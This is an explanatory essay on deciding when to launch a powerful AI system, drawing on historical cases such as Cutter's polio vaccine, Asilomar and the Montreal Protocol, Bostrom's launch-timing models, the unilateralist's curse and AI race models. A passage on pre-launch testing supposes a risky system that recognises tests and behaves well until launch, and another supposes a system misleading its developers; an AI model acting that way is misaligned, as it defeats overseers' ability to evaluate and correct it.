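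Officials found the problem quickly because polio can paralyse within days or weeks, doctors already reported cases, and they could compare the children who received Cutter's vaccine with those who received other companies'. Cutter's batches were also easy to withdraw because other companies' vaccine could replace them. The recall came too late for the people already paralysed, but vaccination resumed within weeks. Giving up on the vaccine altogether would have been a much larger mistake, since the United States had nearly 58,000 cases of polio in 1952.

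### The pause in genetic engineering

Biologists working on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, paused their work before anyone was hurt. Once they learned to put foreign genes into bacteria, some worried that genes for cancer or drug resistance might escape from the laboratory. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) notes that the same work encouraged people who hoped to build an industry on it.

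In 1973, biologists asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger of recombinant DNA experiments. In April 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg convened a small group, which published a letter on 26 July calling for a moratorium. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the moratorium covered only the experiments the group considered most dangerous, which used animal tumour viruses or would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested, but all of them complied.

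In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume under precautions matched to its estimated danger. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, this led to federal safety guidelines in 1976. The guidelines lacked a good process for revising them, and some members of Congress wanted a new regulatory agency, which may have made officials slower to change them. Regulators did not relax the rules substantially until the early 1980s, after years of experiments without a known accident.

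The caution probably delayed the research by no more than two or three years. The delay did little harm, partly because few laboratories could do the work and no industry depended on it yet. Even if the caution delayed genetically engineered insulin, which went on sale in 1982, diabetics could use insulin from pigs and cattle in the meantime.

The safe record since then is good evidence that ordinary gene cloning is not very dangerous. It doesn't show that the moratorium was a mistake, because the biologists of 1974 didn't have that record and knew that a short delay would do little harm.

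### Hayek, Collingridge and Scott

In four of the five cases, someone gave a clear warning about the harm. The time others took to act on these warnings varied enormously.

| Case | Early warning | Main response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Leap Forward | April 1958 (report of food shortages) | Early 1961 (national relief) | Nearly 3 years |
| CFCs | 1974 (Molina and Rowland) | September 1987 (Montreal Protocol) | 13 years |
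| Cutter's vaccine | 25 April 1955 (new polio cases) | 27 April 1955 (recall) | 2 days |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 (biologists' request) | July 1974 (moratorium) | About 1 year |

The vaccine's delay would be months rather than days if the count started with Eddy's monkeys.

The economist Friedrich Hayek explained in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* why a central planner may miss what many other people can see. Much useful knowledge is about particular times and places, and the people who have it can't pass it all on. Market prices summarise some of it. When grain runs short in one county, its price rises and merchants bring more, even if they don't know what caused the shortage. China had suppressed that signal by 1959, whereas Indian farmers could look at a neighbour's wheat and decide for themselves whether to grow it.

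But prices don't ensure that anyone responds to need. Bengal had grain markets in 1943, when about three million people died in a famine, many of them because they couldn't afford the food on sale. The price of a can of hairspray didn't include the damage it would do to the ozone layer. The people who used it had no special knowledge of that harm, and the crucial evidence came from chemists and a research station in Antarctica. Hayek's argument is therefore strongest for harms that people notice where they live and work.

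David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* describes what is now called Collingridge's dilemma. When a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know enough about its effects. By the time they do, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. CFCs fit the dilemma well, since governments could have stopped them easily in 1930 but had no reason to. Yet the Montreal Protocol shows that a well-established industry can still change. Cutter's vaccine largely avoided the dilemma because the harm appeared within two weeks.

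Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer options whose mistakes would show up quickly and be easy to correct. The biologists at Asilomar started with strict rules and relaxed them as they learned more. This approach works only if people can still learn under the strict rules and someone is willing to relax them.

*Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott's study of failed state projects, begins with foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia. They replaced mixed woodland with evenly spaced Norway spruce (retold in Alexander 2017, *Book Review*). The first generation of trees grew well, and the damage to the soil became clear only with the next.

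Scott advises planners to assume that they can't foresee the consequences of what they do. He says they should "take a small step, stand back, observe, and then plan the next small move" (quoted in Working Library's *Take small steps*). His second rule is to prefer interventions that people can easily undo (from jzhao's notes on the book). He also recommends leaving room for surprises and for the inventiveness of the people affected.

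Small steps would have saved the Prussian foresters only if they had waited for a second generation of trees. Small steps didn't save China, because Mao ignored what the first ones revealed. Some changes can't happen gradually. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, everyone had to switch on the same day. Scott recognised that his argument had limits, and SchansBlog (2018) quotes him denying that he was making a "blanket case" against planning.

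### Can a few cases support a rule?

People remember these cases largely because of how they ended. In *Book Takeaways*, chumbert mentions the criticism that Scott picked examples to suit his thesis, and replies that Scott never claimed the thesis was universally true. That is a reasonable defence of the book, but it doesn't help anyone applying the thesis to a new case.

Such a selection can mislead. Suppose that governments make 1,000 large decisions, 200 of them with poor feedback, and that disaster follows in 20 of those 200 and in 8 of the other 800. A historian who studied only the 28 disasters would find poor feedback in 71% of them and might wrongly conclude that it usually ends badly, when 90% of the decisions with poor feedback turned out fine. Poor feedback does raise the risk here, from 1% to 10%, but the historian can't know that without counting the successes. If 71% of all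 decisions had poor feedback, finding the same share among the disasters would be no evidence that poor feedback raises the risk.

Comparing China with India helps only a little. India tested its wheat first, but it also had elections, a freer press and private farms, and it was changing one crop rather than a whole society. Any of these could explain much of the difference in outcomes.

Refusals of good technologies are even harder to find in the record. If India's officials had kept refusing to fund the wheat trials, yields would have stayed low, and hardly anyone today would cite the decision as excessive caution. A list of famous bets therefore understates how much is lost by saying no.

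The record can also make going ahead look safer than it is. No historian could have described a bet that killed everyone, which is the same problem Tegmark and Bostrom raised about colliders. Near misses can partly fill the gap. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that industry could have developed compounds similar to CFCs with bromine instead of chlorine. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently, and he thought the result might have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere, in all seasons, by the 1970s, when chemists would not have been ready for it. Industry had chosen chlorine for other reasons, so the world's success in protecting the ozone layer owed a good deal to luck.

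None of the five bets threatened to kill everyone at once. The famine was confined to one country, and the ozone loss was global but slow enough for governments to negotiate. Past successes are good evidence for taking other survivable bets, but little evidence about a launch that could cause human extinction. For the same reason, we can't conclude from Asilomar that fears about a new technology are usually exaggerated, or from Montreal that people will notice a global danger in time.

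Comparisons within a case are more reliable because they don't depend on why anyone chose to study it. In the same weeks of 1955, children given Cutter's vaccine developed polio far more often than children given other companies' vaccines. This is strong evidence that a trial's success applies only to the version tested. An AI developer that tests a model and then retrains it before release has the same gap in its evidence.

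The evidence from China is less clear, but it supports having a source of information that the people under evaluation don't control. Provincial officials were responding to the famine while still sending false harvest figures to Beijing. A company's safety testers could face similar pressure if their careers depend on the manager who promised the launch date. Independent testers would be freer to report bad news.

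The ozone case supports acting on a well-argued warning before anyone has measured the harm, at least when the damage will long outlast its cause. By 1985, decades of emissions were already in the air, and no treaty could remove them. Similarly, a developer that publishes a model's weights and then waits for measured harm cannot take the weights back.

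## Choosing when to launch

A developer that decides to launch a highly capable AI system still has to choose when. Waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but meanwhile people die of diseases that the system might cure, and a war or an engineered pandemic could start before the system can help prevent it.

Those continuing dangers are state risks, which build up for as long as a situation lasts. For example, each year that countries keep nuclear missiles ready to fire adds to the chance of a nuclear war. The danger of the launch itself is a step risk (some authors say transition risk), which people take once, when they make a particular change. Delaying the launch by a year adds state risk, but it reduces the step risk if researchers use the year well.

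### A rule for the launch date

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, cites a minimal model of this trade-off that Binder published in 2021. Let *m* be the background hazard, the yearly rate at which other dangers would end everything before the launch. Let *p* be the risk of ruin at launch, which falls at a rate *k* as safety research advances. If the launch risk is *p*₀ today, it will be *p*₀e^(−*kt*) after *t* years, and the chance of surviving until then and launching successfully is

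e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*kt*))

A little more waiting lowers the launch risk at the rate *kp*, but background dangers use up the chance of success at the rate *m*(1 − *p*). People should wait for as long as the gain is larger. The two are equal when

*p* = *m*/(*m* + *k*)

and that is the risk at which to launch. The rule assumes that life after a successful launch would be so much longer or better than life before it that only the chance of getting there matters.

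Suppose a launch today would carry a 50% risk and research halves that risk every five years, so the risk declines at a rate *k* of (ln 2)/5, or 13.9% a year. A person with an average of 40 years left to live has a background risk of death of about 2.5% a year. That person would want the launch to happen when its risk falls to 0.025/(0.025 + 0.139), or about 15%, which takes 8.6 years.

Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would leave ordinary deaths out of the background hazard, because new people replace those who die. If the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, the best time to launch is after 31 years, when the risk from launching has fallen to 0.7%. The table shows how well each launch date serves both aims.

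| Launch date | Risk at launch | Chance that a person alive today lives to see success | Chance that humanity does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After 8.6 years | 15% | 68% | 84% |
| After 31 years | 0.7% | 46% | 96% |

These two people agree about how dangerous the system is and how fast research is making it safer, but they want launch dates 22 years apart because they disagree about whose loss counts.

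Their disagreement also affects what safety research achieves. Suppose the risk is 20% and a developer plans to launch when it falls to 15%, in about two years. If someone discovers a technique that cuts the risk to 15% overnight, the developer will launch at once. The technique brings the launch forward by about two years without making it any safer.

### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Bostrom's paper applies this reasoning to superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Critics often compare building one to Russian roulette. Bostrom, a philosopher who has long warned about human extinction, thinks the comparison is wrong because a person who refuses to play roulette is safe, whereas about 170,000 people already die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to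 live several months, with a risk of death that slowly rises each day. Surgery could kill the patient on the operating table, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many healthy years.

His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. He puts the average remaining life expectancy at 40 years, which is roughly the life expectancy at birth worldwide (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If a superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% of people would die each year, and the average person would live for another 1,400 years. Launching now therefore increases life expectancy if

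(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

or if the risk is below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. If it also made each year twice as good, the limit would rise to 67%.

The model covers only the interests of people who are already alive, which Bostrom calls a person-affecting perspective. He sets aside the impersonal perspective, which also counts everyone who might live in the future. He treats the launch as a single moment, although developers might release such a system gradually.

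### How long should the patient wait?

A patient can postpone surgery in the hope of a better surgeon, and Bostrom's next model asks how long existing people should wait for safer AI. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (2.5%) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (0.07%). His formula gives the highest life expectancy if the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*)

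This is Binder's rule with a small correction for the value of the years people live before the launch. In the earlier example, the correction moves the best launch time from 8.6 to 8.8 years.

The table gives some of Bostrom's results. The columns show the risk of launching today, and the rows show how much that risk falls each year because of research.

| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
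|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(For the 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, Bostrom's own table gives 14.3 years. A reader who recalculated it found 31.4, which is what the formula gives.)

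The waits in the table are short when research is fast, because the danger is soon gone, and also when research is slow, because waiting reduces the risk so little. A short wait therefore doesn't mean a safe launch. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, existing people should accept a 69% risk of immediate death from launching. At 10% a year they should accept a 19% risk, and at 50% a year a 3.4% risk.

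The constant death rate of 2.5% overstates the harm of waiting, at least for the first few years. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, which is less than 0.8% of the eight billion now alive. With a death rate of 0.8%, Binder's rule would delay the launch in the halving example from year 8.6 to year 16 and lower the risk at launch from 15% to about 5%. The death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, so the best launch date for them is between the two.

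Bostrom's results also depend on giving a year of life in the distant future as much weight as next year. If each year counts for 3% less than the one before, the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching falls from 97% to 44%:

1 − (0.0007 + 0.03)/(0.025 + 0.03) ≈ 0.44

Discounting also lengthens the waits. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching now to waiting 29 years. If it falls by 10% a year, the wait increases from 9.4 to 11.3 years.

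That wait shrinks to 6.7 years if life after success would be twice as good as life today. Even if it would be infinitely better, an immediate launch would be justified only at risks up to 34%, assuming 10% yearly progress and 3% discounting, because a better future also means more is lost if the launch fails. When the difference in quality is large, discounting favours an earlier launch, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

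Bostrom then allows for people valuing each extra year of life less than the one before. He sets the coefficient of risk aversion, γ, at 0.26, based on studies of how people value longer lives. This lengthens the wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years and lowers the risk at launch from 25% to 21%.

This is weak risk aversion. As Bostrom says, few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. With γ at 0.26 and no discounting, people would refuse that bet but accept up to about a 40% chance of immediate death for the same prize, since 1 − 2^(−0.74) ≈ 0.40. It is hard to believe that many would. But the same function can't represent much stronger caution, because once γ reaches 1, immediate death becomes infinitely bad, as ruin does under the Kelly rule, and no chance of it is acceptable.

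### A short pause just before the launch

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once a superintelligent system exists, followed by a slowdown as researchers run out of easy problems. Until they have such a system, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. After that, they can test the system itself under restrictions, adjust it and use it to help with their work.

To model this, he divides the time after the system is ready into four phases. In all eight of his scenarios, research reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years and 25% for the next year. The rate is then 5% or 10% for five years, depending on the scenario, and 2% after that. He also assumes 3% discounting, a doubled quality of life and a γ of 0.26.

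Suppose the risk falls by 5% a year, relative to its current level, during the five-year phase. If the system were ready today with a 50% risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years, which is when the two fast phases end. The risk would then be 0.5 × 0.3^0.3 × 0.75, or 26%. Another five years would lower it only to about 20%, and in this model existing people would lose more from the delay than they gained in safety. The best pause is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5%, and 6.3 years if it is 80%.

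Bostrom also considers what would happen if people could speed up the work before the pause. In one scenario, the system is five years away, a launch would carry a 20% risk today, and research lowers that risk by 5% a year until the system is ready. If nobody can change the five years, the best pause is 9.4 months, with a launch risk of about 9.4%. If developers can build the system at once, they should do so and then pause for 1.3 years, launching at a risk of 10.5%. Existing people would then get the benefits 4.5 years sooner, at about one percentage point more risk.

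This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's motto for developers, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Like the other results, it depends on whose losses count. With a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, launching 4.5 years sooner would spare humanity less than half a percentage point of that risk, so the extra percentage point of risk at launch would not be worth it.

The case for hurrying to build the system and then pausing also depends on a burst of progress in safety research once the system exists. Nobody has measured how fast that research would advance, so Bostrom's rates are only illustrations. If the developers couldn't understand the system well enough to improve it, or if it misled them, they would have hurried towards a pause that achieved little.

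The best length for the pause depends on the ordinary death rate. If medicine cut mortality before the launch to the level that Bostrom expects after it, the best pause would increase from 1.3 to 6.3 years for an initial risk of 50%, and to 18 years for an initial risk of 80%. In forum comments, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a later launch attractive to existing people. If near-superintelligent systems instead made the world more dangerous, for example by helping terrorists make biological weapons, the pause should be shorter.

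A pause can also go wrong. Bostrom warns that it might come too early to be useful, move the work to less careful developers or into secret military programmes, or become permanent. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause, so AI might advance more abruptly once it ended. He calls such failures plausible but doesn't estimate how likely they are, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

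### A policy instead of a date

In the models so far, developers know how dangerous the system is. In his last model, Bostrom has them learn this from tests instead. The initial risk could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and the developers consider all seven equally likely. Each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, they run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

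If the system were ready today, the average of the seven risks would be 50%. The first test would take place after about ten weeks, by which time research would have lowered the average to 40%. Using Bayes' rule, the developers would lower their estimate to 24% if the system passed and raise it to 64% if it failed. A single result is quite informative, but such tests are better for identifying a terrible system than for telling a 10% risk from a 20% one.

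The developers now choose a policy rather than a fixed launch date. The policy specifies whether to launch or keep working after each possible series of results. In one scenario, where the system is five years away and research lowers the risk by 10% a year in the meantime, the best policy leads to an average pause of about five months if the initial risk is 1%, and 5.6 years if it is 99%.

Testing can lengthen or shorten a pause. In the same scenario, developers should pause for 1.5 years and launch at an average risk of 15.1% if they can't test. If they can, they should pause for three years on average and launch at an average risk of 11.5%. In another scenario, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. The developers still do better overall, because they no longer make everyone wait for a system that keeps passing its tests.

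The tests help only if the people in charge act on the results, as Bostrom stresses, and if the system behaves the same way in the tests as it would after launch. In the model, a system with a 99% risk has almost no chance of passing several tests in a row, but if it recognised the tests and behaved well until the launch, it would pass them all.

### Existing people and future generations

The best launch date differs among people alive today. If the launch risk starts at 50% and halves every five years, a patient who expects to live another five years would want to launch at once, because Binder's rule says they should accept a risk of up to 59%. Someone with 60 years left should wait 11 years, until the risk is 11%. Bostrom adds that people whose lives are poor or painful have less to lose from a failed launch. A government that gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice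 recommend, should therefore launch sooner.

Bostrom considers an opposing view, that a person who has lived for about 70 years has had a full life and gains little from more. This would favour a later launch, because old people would gain little from success while the young would have the most to lose from a disaster. He replies that old age is unattractive today largely because of illness and loneliness, which a superintelligence might remove. Even now, more than two-thirds of the hospital patients aged 80 and over in one study would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

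Counting future generations changes the answer much more. In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom took the impersonal perspective and concluded that even very long delays in technology could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. If civilisation could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would use up 1% of its future, the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of extinction risk. On that scale, a delay of nine or 31 years hardly matters in itself.

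Bostrom hasn't withdrawn the earlier argument. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyse the impersonal perspective too, but left it for later work that he may never do. Readers who know only the 2026 paper could easily miss that it covers only half of the analysis.

The impersonal perspective doesn't always favour waiting, because a superintelligence might also prevent other disasters. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* suggests that delay tends to reduce the total risk of extinction if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined. This is a useful first test, but it omits how fast the risk from AI is falling. If AI carried a 20% risk that research could not reduce, waiting would only add the risk from other disasters.

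Most people probably care about both themselves and the future, and even a little concern for later generations has a large effect on the best time to launch. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reprogrammed the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy to make the launch safer. With a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 6%. Their life expectancy would still be 1,008 years, down from 1,120. People willing to give up half would wait at least 28 years in every case the commenter tried.

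### Is the gamble acceptable?

Another reader asked Bostrom to compare two deals. In the first, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. In the second, someone kills 97% of the population so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Both give an average life expectancy of 42 years, slightly more than today's 40. Bostrom allows in a footnote that the risk can be interpreted as the expected share of people who die. The second deal is monstrous, but for anyone who wants humanity to continue, the first is even worse, because it will probably leave no survivors.

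Bostrom answered that the go/no-go model was not meant to show that a risk of up to 97% is acceptable, although his paper's table of results is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". A defender could add that the first deal gives everyone the same chance, while the second sacrifices some people for others. But if a fair lottery chose the survivors, the second deal would also give everyone the same chance, and most people would still be horrified. They evidently care about more than their own life expectancy, which is all this model measures.

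Other readers said directly that people want their children to have good lives and don't want the world to end, whether or not they are there to see it. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives but concludes that it roughly cancels out, because grandparents may prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the grandchildren may prefer an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. These preferences can cancel out only among people who are already alive. Someone who hopes to have great-grandchildren one day has a reason to wait, and those great-grandchildren don't yet exist to prefer an earlier launch for that person's sake.

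One commenter asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. Suppose a medieval king had found an elixir with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 95% chance of killing them all. By the go/no-go test he should have used it, since 5% of 1,400 years is 70 years, and hardly any of his subjects had 40 years left to live.

In the forum discussion, Bostrom said that he sees the existing-people perspective as only one part of a more complicated morality, which is easier to study one part at a time. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving everyone who might live in the future. That may be true, but a government can favour its present citizens and still care a great deal about extinction. Few politicians would be indifferent to the end of humanity, even if their own voters had lived satisfying lives.

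In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds this defence too convenient and accuses Bostrom of giving reckless advice while leaving himself room to deny that it is advice. He says the thought of policymakers reading the paper gives him nightmares. He also thinks the analysis replaces people's real preferences with a narrow concern for their own well-being. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, and he objects that Bostrom never mentions consent.

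Bostrom had already answered a similar complaint by saying that patients decide about their own surgery, and that calculating the odds can help them do so. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it exposes a weakness in the analogy, because launching would be like operating on eight billion patients at once when most of them might refuse. Häggström's charge of recklessness is harder to assess. Bostrom states the paper's limits clearly, but he repeats without qualification in the conclusion that surgery is the appropriate analogy, and a reader who skips to it could take that as his overall view.

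It is also uncertain whether a superintelligence could stop ageing, and whether the people who controlled it would share the treatment. If success added only 20 years of life, existing people in the halving example should wait 16.5 years instead of 8.8 and launch at a risk of 5% instead of 15%. But a small chance of a much longer life would restore most of the original result. With a 10% chance of living another 1,400 years and a 90% chance of living another 60, they should launch after about ten years at a risk of 12%. Anyone who distrusts calculations that depend mainly on an unlikely but very large benefit has the same reason to distrust this one.

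Some commenters also objected that Bostrom pays too little attention to other ways of extending life. If ordinary medicine has a good chance of defeating ageing within a few decades, many people alive today could live long enough to benefit without the risk of a launch. Others feared outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the system. Both possibilities would favour a later launch, but nobody in the discussion offered a reliable estimate of either.

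### When faster progress lowers the total risk

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in a 2020 paper that faster technological progress could lower the risk of extinction, and later developed the argument with the economist Philip Trammell. He suggested that humanity may be passing through a "time of perils", when people are advanced enough to build weapons that could end civilisation but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could make each year of this period more dangerous but still improve the chance of surviving it by ending it sooner.

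Suppose the period lasts 50 years and carries a 0.2% risk of extinction each year. The total risk is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or 9.5%. If faster progress shortens the period to 25 years without changing the yearly risk, the total falls to 4.9%. Even if the yearly risk rose to 0.3% during those 25 years, the total would be only 7.2%.

Greater wealth may also make people more willing to pay for safety, because of the same diminishing returns to consumption that lowered the break-even risks in Jones's models. If this effect is strong enough, a society that chooses its safety spending well can reduce the yearly risk fast enough to have a real chance of never suffering a catastrophe. If a society neglects safety as it grows richer, faster growth may only bring it more dangerous technology.

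The argument is strongest for state risks, because moving faster leaves less time for them to build up. Speed doesn't reduce a step risk and may increase it by leaving researchers less time to prepare. Suppose the 50-year period ends with the launch of a superintelligence with a 5% risk. Cutting the period to 25 years, at the original 0.2% a year, would lower the total risk only if the hurried launch had a risk below about 9.6%.

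Faster progress in vaccines or clean energy could therefore make the world safer without making the launch of a superintelligence any riskier. Faster progress in AI would also bring the launch forward. By Binder's rule, an earlier launch lowers humanity's chance of success if the risk is still above *m*/(*m* + *k*) at that point.

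## Who may take the decision

A launch date that suits a dying patient may be decades too early for a child, but both have to live with the date the developer picks. The developer also has its own interests. Suppose a launch has an 80% chance of adding 100 to the value of the world and a 20% chance of destroying 500. The company that owns the system would collect 10 of the gain, and can't lose more than the 20 it is worth:

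company: (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 20) = 4

everyone: (0.8 × 100) − (0.2 × 500) = −20

The launch is a good bet for the company but a bad one for the world. Decision-makers can also be too cautious. An official who would be blamed for a disaster but not credited for the diseases a system cured will refuse some launches that would benefit everyone.

Leaving the decision to people who care only about the common good isn't enough if several of them can act separately.

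### One optimist among five

Suppose five laboratories have similar models and want only what is best for humanity. Publishing the weights would do more harm than good, but each laboratory has an independent 10% chance of judging otherwise. The weights stay private only if all five judge correctly, so the chance that at least one laboratory publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The chance rises to 65% with ten laboratories and 88% with twenty.

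The most optimistic laboratory in effect decides for all the others. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse*. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares it to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

A bidder who knows about the winner's curse bids below their estimate of the item's value, and a laboratory can make a similar correction. Suppose harmful and beneficial releases are equally common, and five laboratories make independent assessments that are each right 90% of the time. A laboratory with a favourable assessment would put the odds of benefit at 9 to 1. But its decision matters only if the other four hold back. If they do so because their own assessments were unfavourable, the odds fall to 9 × (1/9)⁴, or 1 to 729,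 so the laboratory should hold back too.

If every laboratory reasoned this way, nobody would publish anything, and the others' silence would stop being evidence. If a beneficial release gains as much as a harmful one loses, the best common rule for laboratories that can't confer is for each to publish about half the time when its assessment is favourable. This lowers the chance of a harmful release from 41% to 23%, while beneficial releases still go ahead 95% of the time. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* similarly argues that the curse is not an inevitable flaw of collective action, because it weakens when people allow for their own fallibility.

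Laboratories that can consult each other do much better. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone. The laboratories could follow it by voting, by sharing their evidence before anyone acts, or by deferring to the group's view. The table shows how often five laboratories would make each kind of mistake under different voting rules.

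| Who has to agree | Harmful release goes ahead | Beneficial release is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four of the five | 0.05% | 8% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

The last row shows the reverse of the curse. If every laboratory has a veto, the most pessimistic one decides, and a single mistaken refusal can block something good.

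In this five-person vote, majority rule is best if wrongly approving a release and wrongly refusing one are equally bad. An irreversible release may justify requiring four votes for approval, as long as a refusal would be easier to reverse. No voting rule helps if all five people rely on the same flawed test, because they will all make the same mistake.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the principle of conformity and notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record does not support it. Lone dissenters have often been right, as Bernice Eddy was about Cutter's polio vaccine. But Eddy gave a warning, which her superiors could have checked or ignored. Nobody can ignore a dangerous model once a laboratory has published it. The objection therefore gives good reason to protect people who speak out alone, but less reason to let them take irreversible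 steps alone.

### How rivals trade safety for speed

Real laboratories also want to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

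A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. It also makes its AI riskier by ε in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

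*s* = μ/(*en*)

or, if that is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2, which means that the largest possible difference in capability is worth twice as much as dropping all precautions.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
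| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity between teams and a larger number of teams both increase the danger, as one would expect. More surprisingly, so does information about the teams' capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to cut corners on safety, and so does a leading team that learns a rival is close behind.

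More teams can also make the race safer. If μ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. This happens because only weak teams skimp on safety in that case, and the strongest of five teams is rarely weak.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, each devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

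It can be rational for a firm to join a race to build AGI even when winning has a negative expected value, because a catastrophe would affect the firm whether or not it took part, as Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026). Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster in which every firm loses 100, and otherwise the winner gains 100. Winning then has an expected value of −20. But a firm that stays out while a rival wins can expect −60, and entering with a 50% chance of winning raises that to −40.

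In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it may reduce the risk when there are few firms, because they can also put more into safety. A cap on computing power could therefore increase the risk when firms are few. A firm that credibly commits to caution can also lead its rivals to slow down, and a cautious public project might do the same. Executives who ask for regulation may be acting in their own interest, since shared rules would relieve the pressure on them to skimp on safety.

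Competition can even make firms wait too long. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may delay a launch to learn from their rivals' experiments. Premature launches are more likely when being first is a large advantage and when the firms' systems rely on similar technology.

### When rivals hold back

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would hold back without government intervention.

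In their model, safety research advances at a fixed rate *g*, on a scale where 1 is the fastest a firm can develop its AI. The firms are safe until one of them gets ahead of safety research. After that, a disaster that would end both firms' profits arrives at a hazard rate λ, which is constant in the simplest case. A firm's progress raises its own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β.

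If both firms race instead of holding back to the pace of safety research, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). When λ is below this amount, they would rather race together than hold back together, so they race. A firm that holds back while its rival races gives up (1 − *g*)α in growth. When λ is above that amount, holding back is worthwhile even against a rival that races, so a race can't last. When λ is between the two amounts, each firm will hold back if it expects the other to, and race otherwise.

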